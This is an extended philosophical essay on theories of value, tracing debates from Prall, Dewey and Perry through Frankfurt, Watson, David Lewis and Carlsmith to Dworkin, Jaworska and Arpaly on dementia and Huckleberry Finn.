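Prall and Dewey argued about the theory in print for several years. Prall published "In Defense of a Worthless Theory of Value" in 1923, and Dewey answered the same year in "Values, Liking, and Thought". Prall replied in "Value and Thought-Process" (1924), and Dewey returned to the subject in "The Meaning of Value" (1925).

Dewey and Prall agreed that nothing has value unless somebody likes it, but they disagreed about whether the liking must include thought. Dewey complained that "liking" can mean either a blind pull towards something or an appreciation of what that thing is, and he thought that only a liking with some thought in it makes a value. Prall did not deny that thinking can lead people to like things, but he held that the value occurs in the liking and not in the thinking that led to it.

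A woman might hear a fugue as a muddle until a friend teaches her to follow the separate voices, and then love it. Dewey could say her understanding is now part of what she feels, because without it she would be enjoying something else, if she enjoyed anything. Prall could say her understanding let her hear the fugue properly, and that the fugue has value for her because she likes what she hears.

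An argument in Perry's 1914 paper helps Prall here. Perry wrote that an interest either creates a value or detects it, and cannot do both, because there would be nothing to detect until the interest had created it. He held that "To like or dislike an object is to create that object's value." If the woman knows that she likes the fugue, she knows of its value, but that knowledge is a separate judgment about herself. Her belief that Bach wrote the piece is also a separate judgment, and it might be a condition of her liking without being part of the fugue's value. Perry thought that philosophers who spoke of "valuation" or "funded meaning" had failed to distinguish the liking from these judgments. Dewey used both kinds of expression.

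The argument is good against anyone who says that we perceive a thing's value by liking it and that the same liking creates the value. It is less damaging to Dewey, who could say that liking and thinking together make the value, and that a further judgment is needed to know it. By then Prall was largely asking what value consists in, while Dewey was asking which values should guide people's choices. In *The Construction Of Good* Dewey allowed that values may be "connected inherently with liking", though not with every liking. He came closer still to Prall when he admitted, late on, that he had separated valuing too sharply from judgment. If nearly all adult likings involve some thought, most of what Prall called values could meet Dewey's condition, and the clearest remaining disagreement would be over the likings of infants and cats.

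### Lewis: finding value and predicting it

C. I. Lewis tried to keep what was right in both positions. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), he held that people find value directly in experience. A listener enjoying a violin sonata does not infer that the experience is good, any more than she infers that sugar tastes sweet. She can lie about her enjoyment, but the enjoyment itself is not a judgment that could turn out to be false.

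She does make a judgment when she says that the violin is good. She is predicting that she will have experiences of this kind if she listens to someone play it competently. She may be wrong, and can find out by listening again. Lewis therefore agreed with Dewey that judgments about the value of objects can be tested, and with Prall that the experiences used to test them can be good without any judgment.

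The encyclopedia entry *Value and Valuation* uses a violin to explain Lewis's kinds of value. A piece of wood is useful for making the violin, and the violin has instrumental value as a means to music. The music has "inherent" value if hearing it is enjoyable. Only the experience of hearing it has "intrinsic" value; it is good for its own sake, and it may also contribute to a good evening. Lewis thought that instrumental and inherent value both presuppose intrinsic value. If nobody ever enjoyed hearing music, the violin and the wood would lose the value they get from it.

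Lewis was closer to Prall than to Perry about what has value. Perry thought that wanting something gives it value, as enjoying it does, although he saw that what someone works to get may have no value for him once he has it. On Perry's account, a smoker who craves a cigarette he will not enjoy gives it some value. Lewis's account implies that smoking it has no intrinsic value, and that the smoker is making a false prediction if he says it will be good.

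### The regress argument

Lewis points out that some kinds of value presuppose another kind. This suggests a general argument against the claim that a liking has value only after it has been appraised.

1. A person appraises a liking by working out its consequences.
2. A consequence counts for or against the liking only if she likes or dislikes it, or likes or dislikes something else that it leads to.
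3. If no liking or dislike counts until she has appraised it, she must appraise her attitude to the consequence before it can count.
4. To do that she must look at further consequences, and her attitudes to those need appraisal in turn.
5. She cannot finish an endless series of appraisals. If the series comes back to the liking she started with, it relies on the very thing she was trying to test.
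6. So either no appraisal ever succeeds, or some likings and dislikes count without having been appraised.
7. Some appraisals do succeed, so some likings and dislikes count without having been appraised.

Ruth's appraisal of ice cream succeeded because she dislikes stomach ache. She could give a reason for disliking it, such as that it keeps her awake, but that reason would depend on her dislike of lying awake. Eventually she would reach something she dislikes for no further reason. Dewey himself had used much the same reasoning in *Educational Values* when he wrote that some goods "are just goods".

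In his later work, he replied that every stopping point is provisional, as Ruth's liking for the lactose-free kind was. He called ends "redirecting points in action". People can reconsider even their dislike of pain. A patient recovering from a knee operation may learn to welcome a certain ache during her exercises, because it means the joint is loosening.

Brand Blanshard, a former pupil of Dewey's, objected in "Instrumentalism", a chapter of his book *Reason and Goodness* (1961), that if the value of an end and the value of its means each depend on the other, nobody can work out either. He described climbing Burke Mountain in Vermont for the view. The climb is tiring, and on some days it isn't worth the effort, but he could judge this only because he could value the view and the effort separately and then compare them.

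Dewey took a counterexample from Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside it, some people discover how good the meat tastes, and they start burning down houses to get more. Dewey argued that if roast pork had its value apart from the means of getting it, burning down houses for it would not be absurd. Blanshard found this reasoning astonishing, and he was right, because a person can think that the pork is delicious and also that it is not nearly worth burning down a house for.

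Blanshard's charge of circularity needs a qualification, because two values can depend on each other and still be definite. If *x* is half of *y* plus 3, and *y* is half of *x*, then *x* is 4 and *y* is 2. Without the 3, both are zero. In the same way, a person's likings can adjust to one another, as Dewey described, provided that some of them have worth that they did not get from the others. The regress argument establishes only that some likings must have such worth.

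Dewey's reply therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that certain likings are beyond all criticism, but not against someone who thinks that some likings must count before they are appraised. Ruth could appraise any one of her likings, but it does not follow that she could appraise all of them before letting any count. While the patient reconsiders her dislike of a sore knee, she relies on her wish to walk without appraising it, even though she may reconsider that wish next year.

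The regress argument shows only that some likings count before appraisal, while Perry claimed that any liking does. Someone could accept the argument and still think that only a few basic attitudes, such as the dislike of pain, count in this way. Perry would ask what standard picks them out, and would suspect that this standard was the person's real theory of value. Those who want to exclude some likings therefore have to justify doing so, but Perry's reply does not show that they can't.

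### Tastes that need no defence

Outside philosophy, people often express this view by saying that there is no arguing about taste. *You are not too “irrational” to know your preferences*, an essay by a therapist, defends a careful version. In its example, Ash wants to stop for ice cream because it will be tasty, and Bryce objects that ice cream is fattening and that the money could buy malaria nets. Ash can consider both objections and still want the ice cream. The essay argues that wants are experiences, not assertions, so they cannot be mistaken and Ash does not have to defend them.

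The beliefs and demands attached to a want may need justifying even when the want itself does not. A woman who would like her partner to wash the dishes now and then doesn't have to justify that, even if he earns five times as much as she does. But if she insists that he doesn't love her unless he washes them, she is making a claim that may be false. The essay also says that people may have to justify actions that affect others. This is close to the distinction Perry drew with his lace example.

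Commenters on the essay doubted that wants and beliefs are so easy to separate. One pointed out that people may come to love a flavour of ice cream they disliked the first few times. Another argued that a smoker's urge for a cigarette includes a prediction, possibly wrong, that smoking it will be good. A third said that after moving to a new city they were careful not to buy ice cream at the corner shop even once, because one visit tends to lead to dozens. The author agreed that preferences change, but maintained that at any moment a person either feels a want or does not.

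A taste cannot be false, but it can still be worth discussing, and people may have grounds to criticise it. Dewey called tastes "the one thing worth disputing about", by which he meant that people should inquire into which ones to cultivate. The reader who avoids the corner shop is doing this, and need not think that wanting ice cream is an error.

A taste for cruelty is a harder test of the view. Blanshard imagined a man, Jones, whose dog climbs on his bed with muddy feet and tears the bedspread. Jones is furious and beats the dog because he wants to hurt it. The everyday view can handle this case, since Jones has to answer for what he does to the dog. He may also be assuming that the dog knew better, and if it didn't, his anger rests on a mistake.

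Suppose another man, Owen, enjoys seeing animals in pain. He never causes it or seeks it out, and he has no false beliefs about it. When he passes an injured dog, he likes what he sees. He has no action or belief to defend, so if tastes need no defence, there is nothing to say against him. Most people would still think something is wrong with his liking.

Perry's theory implies that Owen's liking gives the dog's suffering some value. The dog's own aversion gives it disvalue, and so does the distress of anyone else who sees it. Perry could add that a liking for another creature's pain can never be in harmony with that creature's interests, and so must rank below likings that others can share or at least tolerate. But he could not say that Owen's liking counts for nothing. Blanshard thought this was wrong because an animal's suffering is bad whatever anyone wants, and would be bad even if the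 animal were alone in the universe. He aimed the objection at Dewey, but it applies more directly to Perry, who did not require a liking to pass any test.

Lewis's theory places intrinsic value in experiences, so it does not imply that the dog's pain becomes good. It still implies that Owen's enjoyment is good in itself, however bad the scene is as a whole. Some people may accept that, but anyone who thinks his enjoyment makes the scene worse has to give up the claim that every liking confers value. They can do so without requiring that ordinary likings first pass a test, because they object to what Owen likes, not to his failure to examine it. Appraisal in Dewey's sense might not help, because Owen could trace every consequence of his taste, find that it does no further harm, and go on liking what he sees.

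## The view that a value is a desire one endorses

Suppose that Owen, who enjoys seeing animals in pain, is ashamed of it and wishes he felt differently. On Perry's theory, the sight still has some value for him. Other philosophers would say that Owen likes what he sees but does not value it, because he doesn't approve of liking it. On their view, a value is a desire that a person endorses, or approves of on reflection. A woman who loves her work and is glad that she loves it has a value, even if she has never had to defend it. Philosophers who hold this view disagree mainly about what it is to approve of a desire.

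### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied the basic idea in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971; reprinted in Watson 1982), though he was writing about freedom and said little about value. He called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or lack such a desire a second-order desire. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, while wanting never to take it. Frankfurt was more interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act.

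Frankfurt described three addicts who have the same physical craving and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can sensibly say that the craving moved him against his will, although the craving is his own. Another addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may feel the same conflict and may plan cleverly to get his supplies, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade. If a value is a desire one endorses, only the willing addict values taking the drug.

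Real people have been in the unwilling addict's position. In *What is it like to be an addict*, Flanagan recalls sincerely telling himself, his loved ones and mental health professionals that he wanted not to use, and then using again and again. His testimony alone cannot establish what his disapproval consisted in, but it makes it hard to maintain that people value whatever they keep choosing.

The willing addict has met nothing he recognises as trouble, so on Frankfurt's account a person can endorse a desire without any challenge. Acting on an endorsed desire need not take effort either. Frankfurt observed that some people who want to be kind are moved by kindness without forethought or self-control. He also thought that adults can be wantons about some of their desires, and Marta seems to have been one about beef until her nephew spoke up. Her nephew's question could have changed that,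 but so could an idle thought.

Frankfurt allowed in a footnote that a person may form a second-order volition capriciously, without moral concern or serious thought. He wrote that second-order volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

### Watson's objection and his alternative

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a desire about a desire should have any special standing. The unwilling addict wants his desire to refrain to prevail over his craving, but that is just another desire. He might not care whether he acts in line with it, just as the wanton does not care which of his own desires prevails. If caring requires a third-order desire, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

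Frankfurt had anticipated this objection and replied that when a person identifies "decisively" with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can say that no further question arises about whether he wants to want this. Watson called the reply arbitrary. If a decisive commitment is only a refusal to consider higher orders, it gives the desire no authority. If it is something more, the desire's authority is explained by the commitment rather than by the orders of desire.

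In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt proposed instead that a person identifies with a desire when he is satisfied with it, meaning that he has no inclination to change it. Being satisfied does not require a further desire, so the regress stops. But a person can easily be satisfied with a desire that nobody has ever questioned. Frankfurt therefore added that the satisfaction must come from the person's understanding of his own state of mind, which brings back the reflection that second-order desires were meant to explain.

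Watson thought that valuing something means judging it good, and that people can want things they don't judge good at all. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Watson thought that these people see no value in the act, not even a little that is outweighed. He said that his examples contradict Perry's definition of value.

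He also contrasted two men who give up sex. One thinks that sex is good but that celibacy would make his life more fulfilling, so he gives up something he values. The other believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and thinks he has lost nothing. This contrast weakens an argument for Perry that only his theory explains why Marta makes a sacrifice when she gives up beef. If she resembles the first man, she still judges that the pleasure of eating beef is worth something, and Watson can explain her loss too.

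Watson described each person as having two systems. The *valuational system* consists of the considerations that, together with the person's factual beliefs, lead to judgments about what to do, all things considered. The *motivational system* consists of the considerations that actually move the person to act. The two must overlap a good deal, because if Marta never felt any inclination to act on a supposed value, that would be evidence that she did not hold it. When the two systems differ, she may judge that she should eat the mushroom pie but eat the stew.

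On this view, a liking can be part of why someone values a thing. People value eating partly because they get hungry, and most would think they had lost something if tasteless capsules replaced both food and appetite. But a feeling that comes from upbringing does not count as a value merely because it sounds like one. For example, a woman raised to think divorce is wicked may still feel guilty about leaving her husband long after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay.

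Watson identified a person's values with the principles and ends that she would state, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admitted that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have worked these out, but he thought they do have long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend. His account therefore includes the possibility of a challenge, although nobody has to issue one.

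Watson's account also better explains what Marta asks herself. She starts by asking whether eating animals is right, not which of her desires she wants to act on. Watson thought that most practical thinking works this way, and that second-order volitions follow from the answer.

This view faces two difficulties. First, as Watson conceded in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), a person can throw herself wholeheartedly into something because it is more fun, even though she doesn't judge it best. Second, a person's approval may itself be a product of conditioning. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asked whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from infancy, might have second-order volitions that work perfectly well. He admitted in a footnote that the problem applies equally to his own theory. Owen might have grown up among people who admired cruelty, and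 might calmly judge his pleasure to be part of a good life, but his endorsement would then give his liking no more authority than his upbringing had.

### Taylor on worthy and base desires

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought that Frankfurt had failed to distinguish two ways of evaluating desires. Taylor calls them weak and strong evaluation in "Responsibility for Self" (1976), which Watson also reprinted. In weak evaluation, a person rejects something she wants only because it conflicts with something she wants more. Choosing between two holidays is usually like this, since she would take both if she had the time and money. In strong evaluation, she judges the desire itself to be worthy or base. Someone who refuses to act on spite because it is petty would still refuse if acting on it didn't interfere with anything else she wanted.

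Taylor's distinction separates two cases that Dewey treated alike. The man who had to choose between a concert and a meal was making a weak evaluation, and another free evening would have solved his problem. If Marta decides that it is callous to have animals killed for her pleasure, no extra time or money will resolve her conflict. Ruth's switch to lactose-free ice cream was also a weak evaluation, since her only objection to her old desire was that it made her ill. Dewey would say she had acquired a value, but she had not made the kind of judgment that Taylor considered essential to being a person.

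Strong evaluation needs contrasting terms. A person understands courage partly by contrast with cowardice, and generosity by contrast with meanness. Taylor denied that people simply choose which of these contrasts to live by. Jean-Paul Sartre had described a young man torn between staying with his mother and leaving to fight the Germans, and had said only his choice could settle it. Taylor replied that the man is torn because both claims already bind him. If his choice created them, he could escape the dilemma by declaring one void.

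Taylor thinks people reflect by trying to put into words something they already sense unclearly. The words can fit well or badly, and finding better ones can change what the person feels. This suggests an answer to the problem of conditioning, because a citizen of *Brave New World* might come to see his contentment as shallow. But he would first need the word "shallow" and some experience to apply it to, and his rulers could keep both from him. Taylor's emphasis on words has helped people who design interviews about values, but one objection to it is that many people value things they could never describe this way.

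### Sen's ranking of rankings

The economist Amartya Sen complained in "Rational Folls" (1977) that his colleagues gave each person a single ranking of the options and expected it to describe her choices, her interests, her welfare and her opinion of what she ought to do. He proposed that people can also rank the rankings, and called the result a meta-ranking. Philosophers were working on similar ideas at the time, including Richard Jeffrey in "Preferences among Preferences" (1974), which Watson mentions.

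For example, suppose Marta is choosing between beef stew (B), fish pie (F) and mushroom pie (M), which can be ranked in six ways without ties. She now prefers beef to fish and fish to mushrooms, but after talking to her nephew she wishes her preferences were reversed. A simple method would be to count how many of the three pairs of dishes each ranking puts in the order she approves of.

| Ranking, most preferred dish first | Pairs in the order Marta approves of |
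|---|---|
| M, F, B (the one she wants to have) | 3 |
| M, B, F | 2 |
| F, M, B | 2 |
| F, B, M | 1 |
| B, M, F | 1 |
| B, F, M (the one she has) | 0 |

If she wanted only for mushroom pie to rank first, she would know only that her goal is one of the top two rankings in the table. With the meta-ranking, she also knows what counts as progress. If she came to prefer fish to beef while still liking mushrooms least, she would move from the bottom ranking to F, B, M, and could think that an improvement.

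Counting pairs does not settle some comparisons between rankings. If Marta's ranking is M, B, F, she eats mushroom pie whenever she can get it, but chooses beef over fish when she cannot. If it is F, M, B, she eats beef only when there is nothing else, but picks fish over mushrooms. To compare the two rankings, she has to decide whether preferring beef to fish is a worse fault than preferring fish to mushrooms, and her ideal ranking of the dishes does not settle this. Sen allowed a meta-ranking to be incomplete, so she could leave the two unranked.

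A meta-ranking gives more information about what a person endorses than a single second-order desire does, but it does not explain why her endorsement should have authority. Sen noted that a meta-ranking could express a morality, a political ideology, or the interests of a class. Watson could ask what makes any of these the person's own.

### Lewis: valuing as desiring to desire

In his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), the American philosopher David Lewis combined endorsement with a test. He held that to value something is to desire to desire it. His example was a thoughtful addict who wants his high, hates wanting it, and wishes he wanted an ordinary, sober state of mind. Lewis concluded that the man values sobriety, although he doesn't yet desire it. Frankfurt's second-order volitions cannot describe this case, because a person can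 want a desire to move him only if he already has that desire. Under Lewis's definition, Marta can value a vegetarian life before she has any desire for one.

A person may value something that is not a value, because she may be picturing it wrongly. In the reissued version of the paper, Lewis (2009) defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This leaves open, among other things, who "we" are and which conditions are ideal. For Lewis, the ideal conditions are those of the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, in which a person pictures, as completely and vividly as possible, how things would be with and without the supposed value realised. Knowing the facts in words is not enough. Marta, for example, may know how many cattle go to slaughter each year without ever having pictured an abattoir.

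Lewis's account therefore depends on how a person would respond to a challenge, whether or not one occurs. Nobody has questioned Marta's twin, but she and Marta are disposed to react in the same way to the same vivid picture, so they have the same values. A liking counts as a value only if the person still desires to desire the thing after imagining it fully.

Lewis accepted that on this theory values depend on what people happen to be like. If people had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze above all else, those would have been values for them. He found this uncomfortable but thought no better candidate existed. Owen is an awkward case for the same reason. He might imagine the dog's pain more vividly than anyone and still want to go on enjoying it.

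Smith (1989) proposed conditions that might exclude Owen. He suggested that something is right if a person would desire it after deliberating according to principles of reason. One such principle might be that if a person can relieve someone's pain, doing so is to that extent desirable. If this principle is valid and covers animals, Owen makes a mistake in not wanting to help the dog, like someone who wants an end but not the means to it. But Smith conceded that there may be no valid principles of this sort, in which case every judgment that an act is right would strictly be false. Lewis thought that calling a disposition "rational" would not help. He seems right that the label adds nothing by itself, so Smith would need an independent argument for the principle before using it against Owen.

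### Which imagined challenge?

Other philosophers idealised the whole person rather than her acquaintance with one thing. They held that what is good for Marta is what she would want if she were fully informed, which includes knowing what every life open to her would be like.

David Sobel argued in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) that nobody could know all this at once. For some people, the experience of growing up Amish includes not knowing what else their society has to offer, so an adviser who has lived in the city cannot know that life from the inside. If she lives the possible lives in sequence, their order matters, because a first concert is different for someone who remembers a thousand others. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is unclear how she would hold so many conflicting outlooks in one mind. Sobel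 also worried that such an adviser might regard the actual person's life as we might regard life after a severe brain injury, and think that person better off dead.

Connie Rosati raised a further problem in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). How information affects someone depends on her character, so a timid person and a bold one can draw opposite lessons from the same journey. To appreciate every possible life, an adviser would need traits that the actual person lacks. Marta can reasonably ask why she should defer to an adviser who has changed that much.

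The best reply to both is to require less information. Sobel later defended a modest version of the view, on which information matters because it lets a person respond to the option as it really is. Marta then needs an accurate idea of what eating beef involves, but does not need to know what it is like to be Amish. Lewis's test can be read this way, but somebody still has to decide which information is relevant. Marta's nephew would show her a film of an abattoir, while a cattle farmer might think she should first spend a week with his family.

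The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose best guess had been a view of this kind, examined its weaknesses in "On the limits of idealized values" (2021). He distinguished simple mistakes from harder cases. If a man is devoted to a puppy and discovers that it is really an unfeeling robot, he will learn that he wasn't getting what he wanted. But people's attitudes often conflict, and then they may have no settled set of wants that knowing the truth would help them satisfy.

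In one of Carlsmith's examples, a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about the novel may call its effect brainwashing, but he will call it insight if he reads the book. Whether his idealised self should read it matters a great deal, because that self's attitudes are meant to determine what is valuable for him. He cannot choose a way of idealising himself by checking which one leads to the true values, since on this theory nothing is a true value until such a procedure has produced it.

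Carlsmith considered three ways to choose the procedure:

- It could be the same for everyone, such as full information. But facts alone do not tell a person how to weigh simple principles against strong intuitions, or one deep wish against another.
- It could be whichever procedure the person now trusts. She may be of two minds about that, and the theory would make her present opinions about reflection immune from error. It would also give her desires about method authority over all her others, which raises Watson's question again.
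- It could be the procedure she would choose after reflecting ideally. That is circular, and a procedure that brainwashed her could easily leave her approving of it.

A defender can hope that most reasonable procedures would lead to similar results, and can accept some vagueness where they don't, just as we accept that some men are bald though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. None of Carlsmith's plausible future selves wants to spend his life eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. Carlsmith concluded that imagined selves are best treated as advisers. A person eventually has to choose which of them to listen to, and her choice partly creates her values.

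This is reasonable, but it gives up some of what made Lewis's theory attractive. Marta's twin was supposed to have her values already, because they were fixed by how she would react. If her reaction would depend on whether she saw the abattoir or stayed with the farmer first, her dispositions do not settle what she values. Something that actually happens to her may have to settle it.

### What trouble teaches that imagination cannot

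If someone had asked Ruth, before her stomach hurt, whether she endorsed her liking for ice cream, she would have pictured a cone and said yes. She would have left out lactose because she didn't know it mattered, and people can imagine only what they have some reason to include. Lewis could reply that the aches only revealed something already true, since Ruth would have known about them if she had fully imagined eating ice cream. He seems to be right about ordinary facts like this. But Ruth could not consult a better-informed version of herself, and Dewey was asking how people find such things out.

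They disagree more deeply when trouble changes what a person cares about. Suppose Marta gives up meat. After a few months she misses beef less than she expected, but she finds it painful to refuse her mother's stew, and she comes to care about family meals more than she ever had. When she imagined all this beforehand, she judged it by the likings she had then, but living through it gave her new ones. This is why Dewey wanted people to treat even careful deliberation as a hypothesis. Lewis could say that the fullest acquaintance would include how Marta would feel at each stage. But to give her those feelings, the imagining would have to change her as much as the months did, and Rosati could ask whether the resulting judgment still belonged to Marta as she is now.

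Acting on a value also requires giving something up, while imagining that one acts on it does not. Marta can sincerely want to want a vegetarian life until the first winter evening when the only food in the house is sausages. This supports Dewey's behavioural test of valuing and Watson's requirement that a value have some influence on action.

However, people do not reliably learn what they value from trouble. The order in which they meet difficulties is mostly luck, so Dewey's account faces the same worry about order as Lewis's. Watson also noted that a strong desire can colour a person's judgment while it lasts, and desires are often strongest in a crisis. Ruth might swear off all desserts during a bad night and change her mind in the morning. If the woman who loves her work lost her job, she would learn something about how much she values it, but it would be strange to say that she had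 only enjoyed it until then.

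## The view that people can value things without reflecting on them

The woman who loves her work may never have asked herself whether she approves of loving it. She worries when a project is in trouble, is proud when it goes well, and gives up weekends for it. Some philosophers think caring in this way is already valuing, or close enough to have the same authority. They draw much of their evidence from people who can no longer reflect on their lives, and from people who reflect but misjudge themselves.

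### Margo's directive

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and did not seem to remember anyone's name, but he thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while she was well, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. If she later needed such treatment, her doctors would have to choose between following the directive and preserving a life she was enjoying.

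Dworkin (1986) had already posed the problem in general terms in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*. What is best for a patient may differ depending on whether we consider her as she is now or in the light of her whole life, of which dementia is only the last stage.

His answer relies on a distinction between *experiential interests*, which people have in whatever they enjoy, and *critical interests*, which they have in whatever they think makes their lives go well. *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* gives the example of a casual golfer, whose interest in a round of golf is experiential. Dworkin held that people who do not share his own tastes are not making a mistake. But most parents think it would be a mistake to stop caring how their children fared.

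A critical interest can outlast the person's awareness of it. *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a sailor who wants his beautiful wooden boat to survive. It makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even after he dies, but not to give a grown woman dolls because she enjoyed them as a child. Dworkin thought that Margo could no longer form critical interests because she had lost her sense of her life as a whole. He concluded that her earlier critical interests were still her most important interests and that the directive should govern.

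The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that a decision made today can affect only a patient's present and future, so interests the patient has lost should not count. The boat example is a good reply, but it is an easy case because preserving the boat does not require harming the sailor, whereas following Margo's directive would end a life she enjoys.

### What a patient can still value

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) challenged Dworkin's premise about what patients like Margo have lost. She argued that many people with dementia can still form critical interests because they can value particular things here and now, without needing a view of their whole lives.

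Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, describes how Jaworska distinguished valuing from merely wanting. Someone who values something thinks it would be a mistake to stop valuing it. They can usually give some reason why it is good, and they accept that they could be wrong. They typically feel pride when they live up to it or shame when they fail to. Someone who merely wants a chocolate may not mind losing the desire. In another of Jaworska's examples, a patient badly wants a new truck but doesn't realise that buying it would threaten his grandchildren's financial security, which he values.

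The truck also shows how someone can have values without being able to act on them. Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks that Dworkin failed to distinguish these two abilities. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still be convinced that helping others is good, but be too confused to work out how to help anyone. Jaworska thinks the woman's carers should work it out for her. She also thinks that if the woman once valued independence above everything and now values her family instead, they should treat her according to her present values.

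Firlik's description of Margo leaves out facts needed to apply Jaworska's 1999 argument to her, because her happiness alone does not show whether she values painting or only enjoys it. If she enjoys painting only as she might enjoy a sweet, Dworkin could still be right about the directive. If she is ashamed of a careless picture and thinks it matters to do better, she has a value that favours keeping her alive.

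The encyclopedia entry also summarises Jaworska's argument that a patient's interest in staying alive can prevail even when she has lost the capacities that make someone a person. Her reason is that a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to a successful life, and the patient has more at stake in surviving. This seems a stronger reply to Dworkin because it does not depend on finding pride or shame in Margo's painting.

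The 1999 account still involves some reflection, since a patient who gives a reason and admits that she could be wrong is ready to answer a question. Jaworska later proposed a less demanding condition, which she called caring. According to Franklin-Hall, she meant a strong and lasting pattern of emotions and attention through which a person treats something as important. A grandmother who watches for a child every afternoon, brightens when he arrives and frets when he is late cares about him, even if she could not say why he matters. Jaworska distinguished caring from valuing, which involves judgments of what is good, but thought caring was enough to give the person's present outlook authority.

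Franklin-Hall points out an odd consequence of Jaworska's view. He describes a Ms. Bell, who always wanted to keep her heirlooms in the family but now, with dementia, delights in giving them to neighbours. Jaworska's view disregards her old wish as long as she cares about anything, so the wish would start to count again if her condition worsened until she could care about nothing. He proposes asking, about each former value, whether the person can still understand why she held it. If she understands but no longer cares, she has changed her mind. If she can't understand, the value is still hers and counts alongside her pleasure in giving. This is more plausible than counting only the earlier outlook or only the later one, although Franklin-Hall sets aside life-and-death cases like Margo's.

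### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a runaway slave is stealing from the owner. He feels so guilty that he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. But when two men hunting for runaways ask who is on the raft, he cannot bring himself to tell them, and leads them to think the man is his father, ill with smallpox. Afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do the right thing.

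The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise. *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007) explains her view that people are praiseworthy when they act in response to the features that make an action right, even if they don't believe it is right. Huck has spent weeks listening to Jim's hopes and fears, and on Arpaly's reading he has come to respond to Jim as a person like himself, though he has never put this into words. Philosophers call what he does inverse akrasia, which means doing the right thing against one's own judgment.

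High-minded talk can be as misleading as Huck's self-reproach. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly quotes a passage in which Madame Bovary sews clothes for the poor and speaks in elevated phrases, and notes that Flaubert does not admire her for it. Someone who judged the two characters by what they said about themselves would probably think she cared about other people more than Huck did.

Arpaly wrote about praise, but other philosophers have drawn conclusions about what people value. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a family of theories on which conduct like Huck's reveals his true values, whether or not he has endorsed or even noticed them. The same paper concludes that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will should stop talking about "real selves". That seems wise, because Huck's guilt is as much his own as his loyalty. We need only say that he values Jim to show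 that he misjudges his own values when he reflects on them, and we don't have to call the rest of him false.

Critics have questioned whether Twain's Huck fits Arpaly's description. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel does not support her lesson, especially given the last part, where Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's needlessly elaborate scheme to free Jim. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) suggests that Huck is morally incapable of betraying Jim rather than inversely akratic. Neither reading much weakens the general point, because Arpaly could invent a boy who fits her description better, and someone who finds that he cannot betray a friend learns how much that friend matters to him.

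*Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007) raises the more serious objection that Arpaly confuses responding without reflection with having an incomplete and provisional commitment to principles. Huck might, for example, have a half-formed principle that one doesn't betray a friend. His reflection would then be unfinished rather than absent, and he could come to endorse what he did. But he has not endorsed it yet, and he already acts as someone who values Jim would. Huck is fictional, but experiments suggest that giving reasons can mislead real people about what they like.

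### What a loss can reveal

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing helps to explain what Huck gets wrong. In *The Afterlife* (2012), he says that valuing something normally involves believing that it is valuable, being prone to various emotions about it, feeling that those emotions are fitting, and treating facts about it as reasons to act. The woman who loves her work believes it is worth doing. She is also disappointed when it goes badly, thinks her disappointment makes sense, and sees an approaching deadline as a reason to stay late.

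Valuing something takes more than believing that it is valuable. Scheffler regards bird-watching and folk dancing as valuable, but does not value them himself. The belief also doesn't require reflection, since a small child can believe that her dog matters without having considered the question. Huck may believe both that Jim matters and that helping him escape is wrong, because the first belief is about a person and the second is about an action. If he judged what he values only by whether he thinks the action is right, he would overlook how much he values Jim.

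Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, thinks that people can value something without believing it is valuable. His example is Rafael, who considers professional sport a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs and reading about the German players. He is disappointed when Germany loses, and thinks his disappointment is fitting. If someone asks whether following football is worthwhile, he still says no, but he sees no reason to stop.

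Rafael might value only the excitement of the tournament. Kubala suggests checking this by watching what he does after it ends. If he keeps following the teams and caring whether they win, he probably values football itself. Rafael's own judgment is therefore only one piece of evidence about what he values, and perhaps not the best one.

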